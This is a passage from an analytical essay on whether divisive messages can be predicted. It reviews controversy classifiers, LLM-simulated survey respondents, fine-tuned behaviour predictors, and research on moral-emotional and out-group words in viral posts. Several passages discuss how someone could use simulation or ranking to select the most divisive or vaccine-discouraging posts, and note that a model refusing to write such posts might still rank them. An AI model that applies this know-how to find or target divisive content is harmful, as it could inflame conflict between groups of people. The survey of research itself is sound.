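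The same problem affects the whole approach. An even split over the purple boathouse gives p × (1 − p) = 0.25, whether or not anglers and swimmers take opposite sides. A better test would use votes from known groups, which the online discussion tool Polis provides by grouping participants according to how they vote on one another's statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses such data to give each statement a bridging score, which is the agreement rate in whichever group agrees with it less. If 90 per cent of swimmers and 20 per cent of anglers agree with a statement, it scores 0.2.

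A statement that everyone rejects also gets a low bridging score, so a low score doesn't prove division. But the two agreement rates give the response gap, which is 70 percentage points here. A model that could estimate both rates for statements on new subjects, before anyone had voted, would come close to doing what the second premise requires.

### Luck and early reactions

Maybe no model can predict controversy well from a message's text alone, because so much depends on other things. Hessel and Lee noted that a sudden news event can change what is controversial, and that a post's reception may depend on who is online. They also cited experiments in which early opinions swayed later ones more than the content did.

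The best measurements of this problem come from work on how far posts spread. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) studied 852 million tweets with links from February 2015. The researchers tried to predict the size of each cascade, the chain of retweets that follows a post. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in cascade size that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

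Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on the tweets with the most complete data. Nothing else the researchers added made much difference. They then simulated a network like Twitter in which the predictor could have perfect knowledge. Predictions there could be much more accurate, but small errors in judging a post's appeal made them much worse.

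Many later systems predict better by using data from the start of a cascade, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". *AutoCas* (2025), for example, uses language models to predict a cascade's final size from its early stages. This works largely because popular posts tend to become more popular, and a writer can't use it to decide what to post. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), some systems given the start of discussions on Bluesky and Reddit often did no better than guessing the average, although a newer system did better. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) reports a "Content Ceiling", a limit on how well a meme's content predicts whether it will go viral.

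These results are strong evidence that nobody can reliably pick the next viral post from its text, but weaker evidence about division. The 2016 study used crude information about content, such as the website's name, a spam score and a topic guessed from the headline. No program analyzed the linked article the way a current language model could.

Spread also depends more on luck than division does. Each retweet exposes new people who may retweet in turn, so a small accident early on can have a large effect on the final size of the cascade. A response gap doesn't build on itself this way. If a researcher shows a notice separately to 500 anglers and 500 swimmers, the order in which they see it doesn't matter. Response gaps should therefore be easier to predict than cascades. Reddit votes probably fall somewhere in between, because early votes affect who sees a post.

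### Forecasting and ranking

Rarity is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants reliable warnings. Suppose 1 post in 100 on a site is highly divisive. A classifier flags 80 per cent of the divisive posts (its sensitivity) and 10 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The site has 10,000 posts:

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highly divisive | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 990 |
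| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 |

share of flagged posts that are divisive = 80 ÷ 1,070 ≈ 7.5 per cent

More than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though this classifier is much better than Hessel and Lee's. On their test, with equal numbers of each kind of post, it would be right 85 per cent of the time. Even if its false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, fewer than half of its flags (80 of 179) would be correct.

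F1 scores also fall on real posts when controversial ones are in the minority. *Topo Goes Political* tested classifiers on Reddit discussions of Indian politics, where 11.4 per cent of the posts kept were controversial. Classifiers that read only the post had an F1 of about 66 out of 100 when the test contained equal numbers of controversial and non-controversial posts, but between 32 and 34 with the natural mix. The scores fell because there were many more non-controversial posts to flag by mistake, not because the classifiers had become worse at telling posts apart. The best system, which used Hessel and Lee's features along with measures of how the discussion developed, reached 45.

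A moderator who deleted all 1,070 flagged posts in the worked example would remove 990 that weren't divisive. Someone looking for divisive posts can tolerate those false alarms, because they only need to know which posts are more likely to divide people. The flagged posts include 80 divisive ones, while 1,070 posts picked at random would include about 11.

Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that explained only about 34 per cent of the variation between individual cascades, yet its predictions were almost exactly right on average (R² of about 0.98). Such a model can't reliably predict how far one tweet will spread, but it is useful to someone who sends thousands. For a similar reason, *The Language of Approval* (2025), which predicts the scores of Reddit comments from what is known when they are posted, judges its programs by how well they rank comments. Its measure, AUC,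 is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

Ranking messages by predicted divisiveness also has limits. Suppose a program scores 1,000 draft notices, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how divisive the notices are. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring draft will have a score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, where a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Its expected divisiveness is 0.3 × 3.2, or about one standard deviation above average, a level higher than that of roughly five drafts in six. That improvement is useful to a website that wants more arguments, but the top-scoring draft is still likely to be much less divisive than the most divisive one.

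## Predicting how opposed groups will react by simulating them

A researcher can ask a language model how an angler would answer a question about a text, then how a swimmer would, and compare the answers, instead of asking a program whether the text looks controversial. A model answering as a person with a given profile is a simulated respondent. If simulated anglers and swimmers react to notices as real ones do, a village editor could estimate a notice's response gap, and even its polarizing effect, before publishing it.

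The method copies an ordinary survey experiment:

1. The researcher writes a profile, such as "a retired postman of 66 who fishes at the lake every weekend".
2. The model reads the profile, then the message, then a survey question, such as how many hours of swimming the village should allow per day.
3. The model answers the same question for the same profile without the message.
4. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of profiles and averages the answers within each group.
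5. The researcher compares each group's average with and without the message.

Suppose the notice proposes that swimmers wear bells to warn fish. Without the notice, simulated anglers want 2 hours of swimming on average and simulated swimmers want 6. With it, the anglers want 1.5 hours and the swimmers want 6.7. The predicted polarizing effect is (6.7 − 1.5) − (6 − 2) = 1.2 hours.

Because a model can start afresh each time, it can answer as a villager who has read the notice and then as the same villager who never saw it, which a real villager can't do. Generating a thousand more answers takes little compute, but it is hard to know whether any of them match what real villagers would say.

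### Seventy survey experiments

The largest test of the method began as an August 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. *Nature* published the final version in July 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments that used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning the original teams had written down their plans in advance. In the *Nature* version, the experiments include 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects of a message or other treatment.

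Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to simulate how Americans would respond in each condition. In the working paper, they reported a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects, and that GPT-4 equalled or beat human forecasters. In the *Nature* version, they described its accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

The correlation stayed high even for studies that weren't yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. So although that data might have covered some of the other experiments, memorization can't explain the result.

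However, the predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, in an account of the *Nature* study. This may not matter to someone choosing between messages. If two notices change people's views by 10 and 20 minutes of swimming, and the model predicts 20 and 40, it still ranks them correctly. The error matters more to someone estimating how much damage a notice would do.

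GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the results in a second archive, which covered 15 megastudies and 606 effects, but they did about as well as experts' pooled forecasts. A megastudy is a single large experiment that tests many treatments against the same outcome, such as twenty messages that all encourage people to exercise.

One likely reason is that the first archive mixes strong and weak treatments on many topics, and a model can score well by telling the strong from the weak. In a megastudy, every treatment has the same aim, and the differences between them may be small. A person with 1,000 drafts about the same lake would also be comparing messages with the same aim, so the megastudies are probably the better guide to how well a search for the most effective message would work.

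Newer models can forecast experimental results released after their training data ended. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models on results that researchers first released in 2026. After screening, she had forecasts for 673 effects from 33 papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. For an outcome that typically varies by two hours from person to person, that is an error of about six and a half minutes. The models did substantially better than always predicting "no effect", which also produces small errors because many real effects are tiny.

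### The difference between the parties

None of these results shows that a model can predict division. The cold-water leaflet moves anglers from 2 hours to 1 and swimmers from 6 to 5, so the gap between them stays at 4 hours. If a model predicts that anglers will go from 2 to 0 and swimmers from 6 to 5, its average predicted drop is 1.5 hours, which is fairly close to the actual drop of 1. But it wrongly predicts that the gap will grow by an hour.

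To predict how much a message will polarize two groups, a model has to predict the difference between the message's effects on them, called the interaction effect. The August 2024 working paper tested this for Democrats and Republicans. The correlation between the predicted and measured differences was −0.03, about what random guesses would achieve. Correcting for measurement noise raised it to 0.41.

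These two numbers suggest such different conclusions that it's worth seeing where the noise comes from. Suppose 1,600 people take part in an experiment, half of them see a message, and their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts an estimate, depends on how many people are in each half:

standard error of the average effect = √(10²/800 + 10²/800) = 0.5

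Now suppose half of the participants are Democrats and half are Republicans. Each party has only 400 people who saw the message and 400 who didn't:

standard error of the effect in one party = √(10²/400 + 10²/400) ≈ 0.71

standard error of the difference between the parties = √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.0

The difference between the parties' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, and it is usually smaller too. If the average effect is 2 points and the parties' effects differ by 1 point, the average effect is four times its standard error, while the difference only equals its standard error. Measuring the difference as clearly as the average effect would take 16 times as many people, or 25,600 instead of 1,600. The experiments in the *Nature* archive averaged about 1,700 participants each, many of whom would have been split among several treatments.

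This noise lowers any forecaster's measured accuracy. Suppose the true differences between the parties have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across messages, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 points, mostly because of chance. Even perfect predictions of the true differences would have a correlation of only 0.5 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.45 with the measurements.

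The simplest correction divides the raw correlation by this ceiling, which would turn 0.18 into 0.40. Dividing −0.03 by a positive number can't produce 0.41, because the result stays negative, so the correction must also depend on something else, such as giving more weight to the differences that the experiments measured most precisely. That may be sensible, but it means the 0.41 depends on the statistical model as well as on GPT-4's predictions, and it would be rash to rely on it heavily.

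There was also little division to predict, as only 15.4 per cent of the effects differed significantly between the parties. At the usual significance threshold, about 5 per cent would have done so by chance even if party made no difference. The original researchers mostly weren't looking for messages that split Americans, so the archive is a poor test of whether a model can find them.

If the correlation is 0.41, someone searching for divisive messages could generate 1,000 drafts and expect the top-scoring one to be about 1.3 standard deviations more divisive than average, by the same calculation as for the text classifiers. If the correlation is −0.03, picking the top-scoring draft would not help.

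A model can predict both Democrats' and Republicans' reactions well and still predict the difference between them badly, if most of what it gets right is what the two parties have in common. Bickley notes that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, and somewhat better for white and Republican samples, but this doesn't show that it can predict how the parties' reactions will differ.

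### Interaction effects in other experiments

GPT-4 had similar trouble with psychology experiments. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 of them with GPT-4 in place of the participants, covering 618 main effects and 138 interaction effects. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, a paper about automated interviews.

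The comparison is a little biased against the model, because published interactions rest on noisier estimates and more of them may have been wrong. An interaction in psychology can also be between two features of an experiment, such as whether a task is hard and whether somebody is watching, and needn't involve two groups of people.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model can tell which people will respond more strongly. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, they gave GPT-4o profiles drawn from a survey of people who had taken part in three foreign-policy experiments. The first described the results of an epidemic policy as either lives saved or lives lost. The second had participants judge whether a damaging military incident was deliberate, and varied the number of deaths. The third credited the same proposal to different authors.

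GPT-4o's simulated participants, like the real ones, showed a clear average effect in the first two experiments and none in the third. Zhu and colleagues then checked 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic to see whether the treatment worked better on some people than others. The simulated and human results agreed in 91 (84 per cent).

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in all 91 cases neither the people nor the model showed a significant difference. GPT-4o reproduced none of the six significant differences that the people did show, and it produced eleven that they didn't.

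However, with 108 tests and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, one would expect 5.4 significant results even if the characteristics made no difference. The six differences may therefore not have been real, in which case GPT-4o was right to miss them. Its eleven false alarms are a bit more worrying, because somebody looking for divisive messages would have pursued them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work use a polarized issue, where the same evidence might persuade some people and harden the views of others.

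They also had simulated participants discuss each problem in a chat, as groups of real people had done. In five of six comparisons, the treatment moved the simulated and human groups in the same direction. But on two of the three problems, members of the simulated groups ended up closer together than members of the human groups did. A simulation of the argument among Alexander's four programmers might therefore have predicted agreement instead of a feud.

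### Do simulated partisans answer like real ones?

Predicting a response gap should be easier than predicting a polarizing effect, because it only requires estimating how each group feels about a message, not how the message will change the group. Researchers have tested a similar ability by having models answer opinion polls.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from information about one real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly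 universal.

A model that maximizes the number of individuals it predicts correctly can exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose 60 per cent of anglers and 40 per cent of swimmers oppose a new bench by the lake. The model should then answer "oppose" for every angler and "support" for every swimmer. It will be right about 60 per cent of them, but it will turn a response gap of 20 percentage points into a gap of 100. If it instead answered at random in the true proportions, its totals would be correct, but it would be right about individuals only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

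*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this kind of conflict in practice: changing the instructions so that a model matches more individuals can make its overall spread of answers less realistic. The study used three models from 2026 to predict the answers of 340 people. On a question about vaccine safety, all three made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats:

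| Model | Average error, Democrats | Average error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 |

The errors are measured in steps on the answer scale, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by more than a step and a half for a typical Republican. On a second question, the differences between groups were smaller. These aren't the largest models of 2026, but they are too recent for age alone to explain the errors.

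Models exaggerate the gaps between groups in some cases and understate them in others, so a researcher can't correct the predictions by shrinking them all by the same factor, and they may not rank messages correctly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that their simulations pulled each party toward an even split, which makes the parties look more alike. Their employer sells surveys of real people, which gives them a reason to find fault with simulations, but no reason to prefer an error in this direction.

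Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group.

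That last comparison counts heavily against the models. In the village, a program that predicts anglers and swimmers both want four hours of swimming would be more accurate than a model that makes a separate prediction for each group. Ratto's groups were defined by characteristics such as age, income and education rather than party, and models may have learned more about parties because people write about them so much. But a searcher who wanted to divide a town or a profession would often need to know about groups that people rarely write about.

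Simulations are more accurate on familiar questions. Morris and colleagues report that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models didn't help. Programs that read only the text also do best on disputes that are already well known.

A simulation can get people's opinions wrong and still correctly predict how a message will change them. For example, simulated anglers might want 3 hours of swimming when real ones want 2, yet both groups might want half an hour less after reading a notice. A simulation can also match people's opinions but wrongly predict the change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point against researchers who defend simulated experiments by showing that the answers look realistic. Its comparisons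 between left-wing and right-wing respondents also came out in opposite directions for Gemini and Claude under the same style of prompt, so the choice of model can change the result of simulating a political divide.

### Members and outsiders

Part of the trouble may be that a model learns about each group from everyone who writes about it. Text about Republicans includes what Democrats say about them as well as what Republicans say about themselves. A model that answers "as a Republican" might therefore answer as Democrats imagine a Republican would, and so could mispredict how Republicans will react.

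In 2025, a group at Berkeley tried to tell these apart by using partisan misperceptions, the known ways members of one party misjudge the other. A simulated Democrat who has really taken on a Democrat's point of view should make the same mistakes about Republicans that real Democrats make. When the researchers gave models long, invented life stories written as interviews, the simulated partisans' misjudgements were closer to real ones than when the models were given shorter profiles.

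*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang et al., 2026) developed the approach further by giving models extended backstories, tying the simulation to a particular time, and filtering out implausible answers. It reports more accurate predictions of behaviour that depends on people's identity. If that holds up for political messages, it would matter more than a general improvement in accuracy, because a feud depends on what each side believes about the other.

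More detail doesn't always help. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins built from a real person's information still don't reproduce that person's views. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group's average, but only if they point in different directions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with people in a series of preregistered studies and describes five systematic distortions, which don't cancel out.

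### Training on what people said

The models discussed so far had general training and learned about the groups from their instructions. Another approach is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data.

In an early example, CommunityLM (2022), Hang Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans. They then prompted both copies to give opinions of public figures and social groups, and compared the output with a national survey. The copies matched the survey much better than several simpler methods did. The equivalent for a village would be to train one model on the angling club's newsletters and another on the swimmers' group chat.

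This avoids the outsider problem, since each copy learns from what members wrote themselves. But people who tweet about politics aren't typical of their party, and the test covered attitudes to famous people and familiar groups, not how either side would react to a new message.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's reactions instead. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each response records how one person answered after a particular experimental treatment, which is what a model needs to learn to predict new responses. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, made predictions for unseen studies that were 36 per cent closer to the real spread of answers than those of the model they started from.

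A model can get better at matching the overall spread of answers without getting better at predicting the differences between groups. For example, it could learn only that people seldom choose the extreme ends of a scale. Still, Kolluri and colleagues have shown that training on past experiments carries over to new ones, and a developer could score a model on party differences instead. The main obstacle is the noise described above. A model can't learn much from badly measured differences, so the data would have to come from very large experiments or from a very large number of ordinary ones. A platform that records the reactions of millions of users has both, and a developer could use the resulting predictor to provide feedback for training a model that writes posts.

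### Simulation as a first sift

Few researchers in this field now argue for replacing human participants with language models. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) call this unreliable in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* and instead study how to combine model predictions with human data. In the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with people's forecasts worked better than using either alone.

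Simulated answers can add very little once real measurements are available. When Zhu and colleagues had data from a quarter of their human participants, the average error in the estimated effects was 0.086 using those people alone and 0.085 with GPT-4o's answers added. A simulation is therefore most useful before anyone has collected data, when it can cut a long list of candidates to a short one, and someone looking for harmful messages would use it the same way.

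Hewitt, Ashokkumar and their co-authors tested this possibility by asking whether GPT-4 could identify which existing social media posts about COVID vaccines would most reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.49. A ranking based on these predictions would put many posts in the wrong order, but using it would be far better than picking posts at random.

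GPT-4 didn't have to write anything for this, and a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts might still rank them. Bickley therefore argues that safeguards should cover ranking and targeting as well as writing. A refusal to rank would be harder to design, because a health agency might request the same ranking to decide which posts to answer first.

But the vaccine test measured harm, not division, so a post that reduced everyone's willingness to get vaccinated by the same amount would still rank near the top.

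## Moral-emotional and out-group words in posts that spread

The third premise is that messages which set groups against each other spread further than comparable messages that don't. To test this directly, a researcher would need to know, for many thousands of posts, how many people shared each one and how far it pushed two groups apart. Websites record shares automatically, but measuring a post's effect on the groups takes an experiment, and nobody can run one for every post. Researchers have instead counted particular kinds of words, such as words of moral condemnation or the names of political opponents, and checked whether posts with more of them get more shares.

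### Counting moral-emotional words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgment and an emotion. A word qualified if it appeared in both of two existing research dictionaries, one of words about morality and one of words about emotion. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, gives "evil", "shame", "punish" and "fight" as examples.

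A program then counts these words in each tweet. "The committee has cut swimming hours" would score 0, and "Shame on the committee for wanting to punish swimmers" would score 2. The program ignores context, so "fight" counts the same in "fight hunger" as in "fight the neighbours". It also misses any word not in the dictionaries, such as "diabolical", which Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020), in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, cite from a tweet against gay marriage.

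The 2017 analysis used a statistical model for counts. In simplified form:

expected retweets = baseline × ratio^(number of moral-emotional words)

The baseline depends on other things that affect retweets, such as how many followers the author has and whether the tweet contains a link or a picture. Statisticians call the ratio an incidence rate ratio. If it is 1, the words make no difference, and if it is below 1, tweets with more of the words get fewer retweets. Brady and colleagues estimated the ratio at about 1.20, or about 20 per cent more retweets for each additional word.

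Suppose a tweet about the village lake would get 10 retweets without any moral-emotional words. With one such word, the expected number is 10 × 1.2 = 12. With two, it is 10 × 1.2² = 14.4, and with three, about 17.3. For an unknown author whose tweets average 0.1 retweets, one moral-emotional word would raise the average to 0.12.

These are averages over many tweets. Ten tweets average 12 retweets if each gets 12, but also if nine get 10 and one gets 30. So the ratio doesn't mean a writer can reliably gain two retweets by adding "evil" to a sentence.

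The researchers call the pattern moral contagion, meaning that readers pass a message on, whether or not they share its emotion. Someone who retweets an angry message may not be angry. Extra moral-emotional words were associated with a larger increase in retweets among liberals and among conservatives than between the two groups.

### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, ran the same kind of analysis on six other collections of tweets, totaling about 380,000. They then replaced the count of moral-emotional words with an absurd measure, the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet. The table gives the ratio for each additional word or letter, before controlling for factors such as followers and links. An asterisk marks a ratio that didn't differ significantly from 1.

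| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02* | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89* | 1.00* |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01* | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of the six collections, and with fewer in the #MeToo tweets. The letters were associated with more retweets in four. In five of the six, a model that used only the letters also fitted the data better than one that used only the moral-emotional words. The researchers were able to add the controls from the 2017 study for two collections. With those controls, the Mueller ratio barely changed, but the COVID-19 ratio fell from 1.15 to 1.01.

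The exercise was meant to show that a large collection of tweets can easily contain statistically significant but meaningless relationships, since a Z in a message is not a plausible reason to retweet it. Long tweets have more of every letter, so the letter count may partly reflect length. But length may not be the whole explanation, because the letters' median effect was positive across dozens of versions of the analysis, some of which controlled for length.

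Burton and colleagues ran all those versions, with different sets of controls and with and without the top 10, 100 or 1,000 tweets, because researchers have to make many debatable choices. One is whether to include extremely viral tweets. In a reaction-time test, researchers can discard an answer that takes ten times as long as usual because the participant probably wasn't paying attention, but a tweet with 100,000 retweets isn't a mistake, so the case for excluding it is weaker. Depending on these choices and on the subject, moral-emotional words seemed to increase retweets, reduce them or make no difference.

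The critique is stronger on method than on whether moral contagion exists. Three of the four collections without a positive effect had fewer than 9,000 tweets. One of the three, on the 2016 election, included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it had no ignored tweets for comparison. For the Women's March, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 1.38, which includes the 2017 estimate of 1.20. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it comes from a large collection and shows a negative effect.

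Bad measurement doesn't seem to explain the #MeToo result either. Burton and colleagues tested how well the dictionaries predicted people's judgments of whether a tweet was moral, using AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 50 per cent. The dictionaries scored 83.2 per cent on #MeToo tweets but only 51.7 per cent on a collection of hate speech. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to find divisive posts by counting dictionary words, since hate speech is presumably where they would most want the count to work.

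### What the replication settled

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded with much more data. They first repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 tweets and found a ratio of 1.15. They had registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to choose the analysis whose result they liked best. According to Hendrix, who reported on an early version of the paper, the tweets' topics included Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the death of George Floyd and masks during the pandemic.

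They then pooled all the available data, from 27 studies by five laboratories covering 4.8 million messages. One version of the abstract gives a pooled ratio of 1.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.19), and the other gives 1.13 (1.06 to 1.20). With either ratio, the tweet about the lake would get about 11 retweets instead of 10, compared with 12 under the 2017 estimate.

The original finding is now very unlikely to have been a fluke, although 20 per cent was probably too high. But the interval describes the average over studies, and the effect on a single subject can fall well outside it, as it did for #MeToo. The pooled result also doesn't answer Burton and colleagues' main objection, because retweet data alone can't establish causation. If somebody poisons a lake, people will write "evil" and also retweet the news, but deleting the word might not reduce retweets at all. This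 kind of bias could affect all 27 studies, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

An experiment can separate the two explanations because the researcher changes the words and keeps the news the same. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people in total. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. People with strong party loyalties or extreme views were especially willing to share such messages.

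These words probably cause some sharing. How much is unclear, because saying in an experiment that you would share a post is different from retweeting it where friends and strangers will see it. Adding one such word to a real tweet might increase sharing by 12 per cent, or by only 3 per cent, with the rest of the 12 due to the kind of news that people describe with such words.

Counting words remains a weak point in this research. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge the moral content of tweets in the three original collections and in Burton and colleagues' six. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of the nine collections. For #MeToo, the ratio was 1.92 using the model's judgments and 0.91 using a dictionary. For gun control, it was 3.73 using the model and 0.98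 using a dictionary.

These large ratios aren't comparable with 1.12, because they concern a tweet's overall moral content, while 1.12 is for each additional moral-emotional word. Five of the dictionary ratios in the comparison are also identical to those Burton and colleagues reported for moral-emotional words, so the comparison may mix the two measures. The model recognized moral tweets with 72 per cent accuracy, hardly better than the dictionaries' 68 to 70 per cent. This is work in progress, and for now it mainly shows how much the result depends on the measuring tool. The 2025 replication is reassuring on this point, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers used GPT-3.5 to identify moral-emotional content.

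### Words about the other side

Moral-emotional words aren't necessarily divisive. "Compassion" is one, and anglers and swimmers would both use moral-emotional words to condemn someone who poisoned their lake. An out-group cue, which is a word or phrase that refers to a group the author or reader doesn't belong to, might be a better sign of division.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, counted words referring to political in-groups and out-groups in 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Most of the posts were from 2016 to 2020. They made one list for each side, with politicians' names and about ten identity terms such as "leftist" or "right-wing". In a post by a liberal outlet, "Trump" counted as an out-group word and "Pete Buttigieg" as an in-group word. For conservative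 outlets, these labels were reversed.

They split the posts into eight datasets. The table gives the change in shares or retweets for each additional word, after controlling for followers, links, pictures and the other kinds of words.

| Accounts | Site | Out-group word | In-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | Twitter | +46% | +10% |
| Liberal news outlets | Facebook | +57% | 0% |
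| Conservative news outlets | Twitter | +29% | +23% |
| Conservative news outlets | Facebook | +35% | +37% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | +113% | −25% |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +58% | +2% |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | +180% | −15% |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +65% | +20% |

Across all eight datasets, each out-group word was associated with about 67 per cent more shares and each moral-emotional word with 10 per cent more. In-group words had no significant effect on average. Rathje and colleagues describe the 67 per cent as an increase in the odds that people share a post, but their model predicts the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is easier to read as a ratio of share counts, like the ratios above. A post that would otherwise get 10 shares would get about 17 with one out-group word, or 11 with one moral-emotional word.

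The average for in-group words hides large differences. On the Facebook pages of conservative outlets, posts that mentioned their own side did as well as posts that mentioned the other side. Members of Congress got fewer retweets when they named their own side on Twitter. This may be because many of those tweets thanked a colleague for supporting a bill, but that is a guess.

Mentions of Donald Trump don't fully explain the result. When the researchers counted only identity terms, each out-group word was associated with 91 per cent more sharing. The figure was 82 per cent when they counted only the hundred most famous politicians on each side, and 43 per cent when they counted only members of Congress, many of them obscure.

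Burton and colleagues' objection also applies here, since nobody changed the words in these posts to test their effect. But a large effect with the same sign in all eight datasets is harder to dismiss than a small one that sometimes reverses. For the posts by news outlets, the results were also similar without the control variables.

It is less certain what the out-group words measure. Rathje and colleagues conclude that animosity drives engagement, but their program counted mentions of opponents whether they were friendly or hostile. One of the most-shared posts from the liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached. One of the most popular tweets by a conservative member of Congress, with 37,872 retweets, asked readers to retweet it to pressure two Democratic leaders. People had reasons to share both posts besides disliking the other side.

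Facebook's reaction buttons provide better evidence of hostility. Across the datasets, each out-group word more than doubled the expected number of "angry" reactions, and at liberal news outlets it more than tripled them. In-group words were associated with 57 per cent more "love" reactions. Out-group words were also associated with many more "haha" reactions, nearly three times as many at liberal outlets, so some of the engagement was probably mockery. Some of the anger may have been about the news rather than the people in it, but at least some was very likely directed at opponents.

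All these accounts belonged to news organizations and politicians, whose followers may be unusually partisan. The effect was larger for members of Congress (99 per cent) than for news outlets (41 per cent), and it could be smaller still for people who rarely post about politics. The posts come from one country in the years before a bitter election, and Rathje and colleagues warn that the result might not hold in other countries or periods.

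### Why people pass these posts on

Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel explain moral contagion with three factors, motivation, attention and design, whose initials give the MAD model its name.

On social media, people often discuss politics in front of a large audience that mostly shares their views. Belonging to a group motivates them to condemn the other side. Doing so makes their own side look better by comparison and shows their friends that they are loyal. Alexander's essay about PETA made a similar argument about why people support doubtful causes.

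People scroll past about 90 metres of messages a day, and they can't share a post they haven't noticed. Brady and colleagues cite a laboratory test of rapid attention in which people were better at spotting moral and emotional words than neutral ones. Tweets containing the words that people spotted most easily also got more retweets.

The design of the sites strengthens both tendencies. The sites show how many likes and shares every post gets, which makes the group's approval easy to measure, and ranking algorithms can show posts that attract attention to more people.

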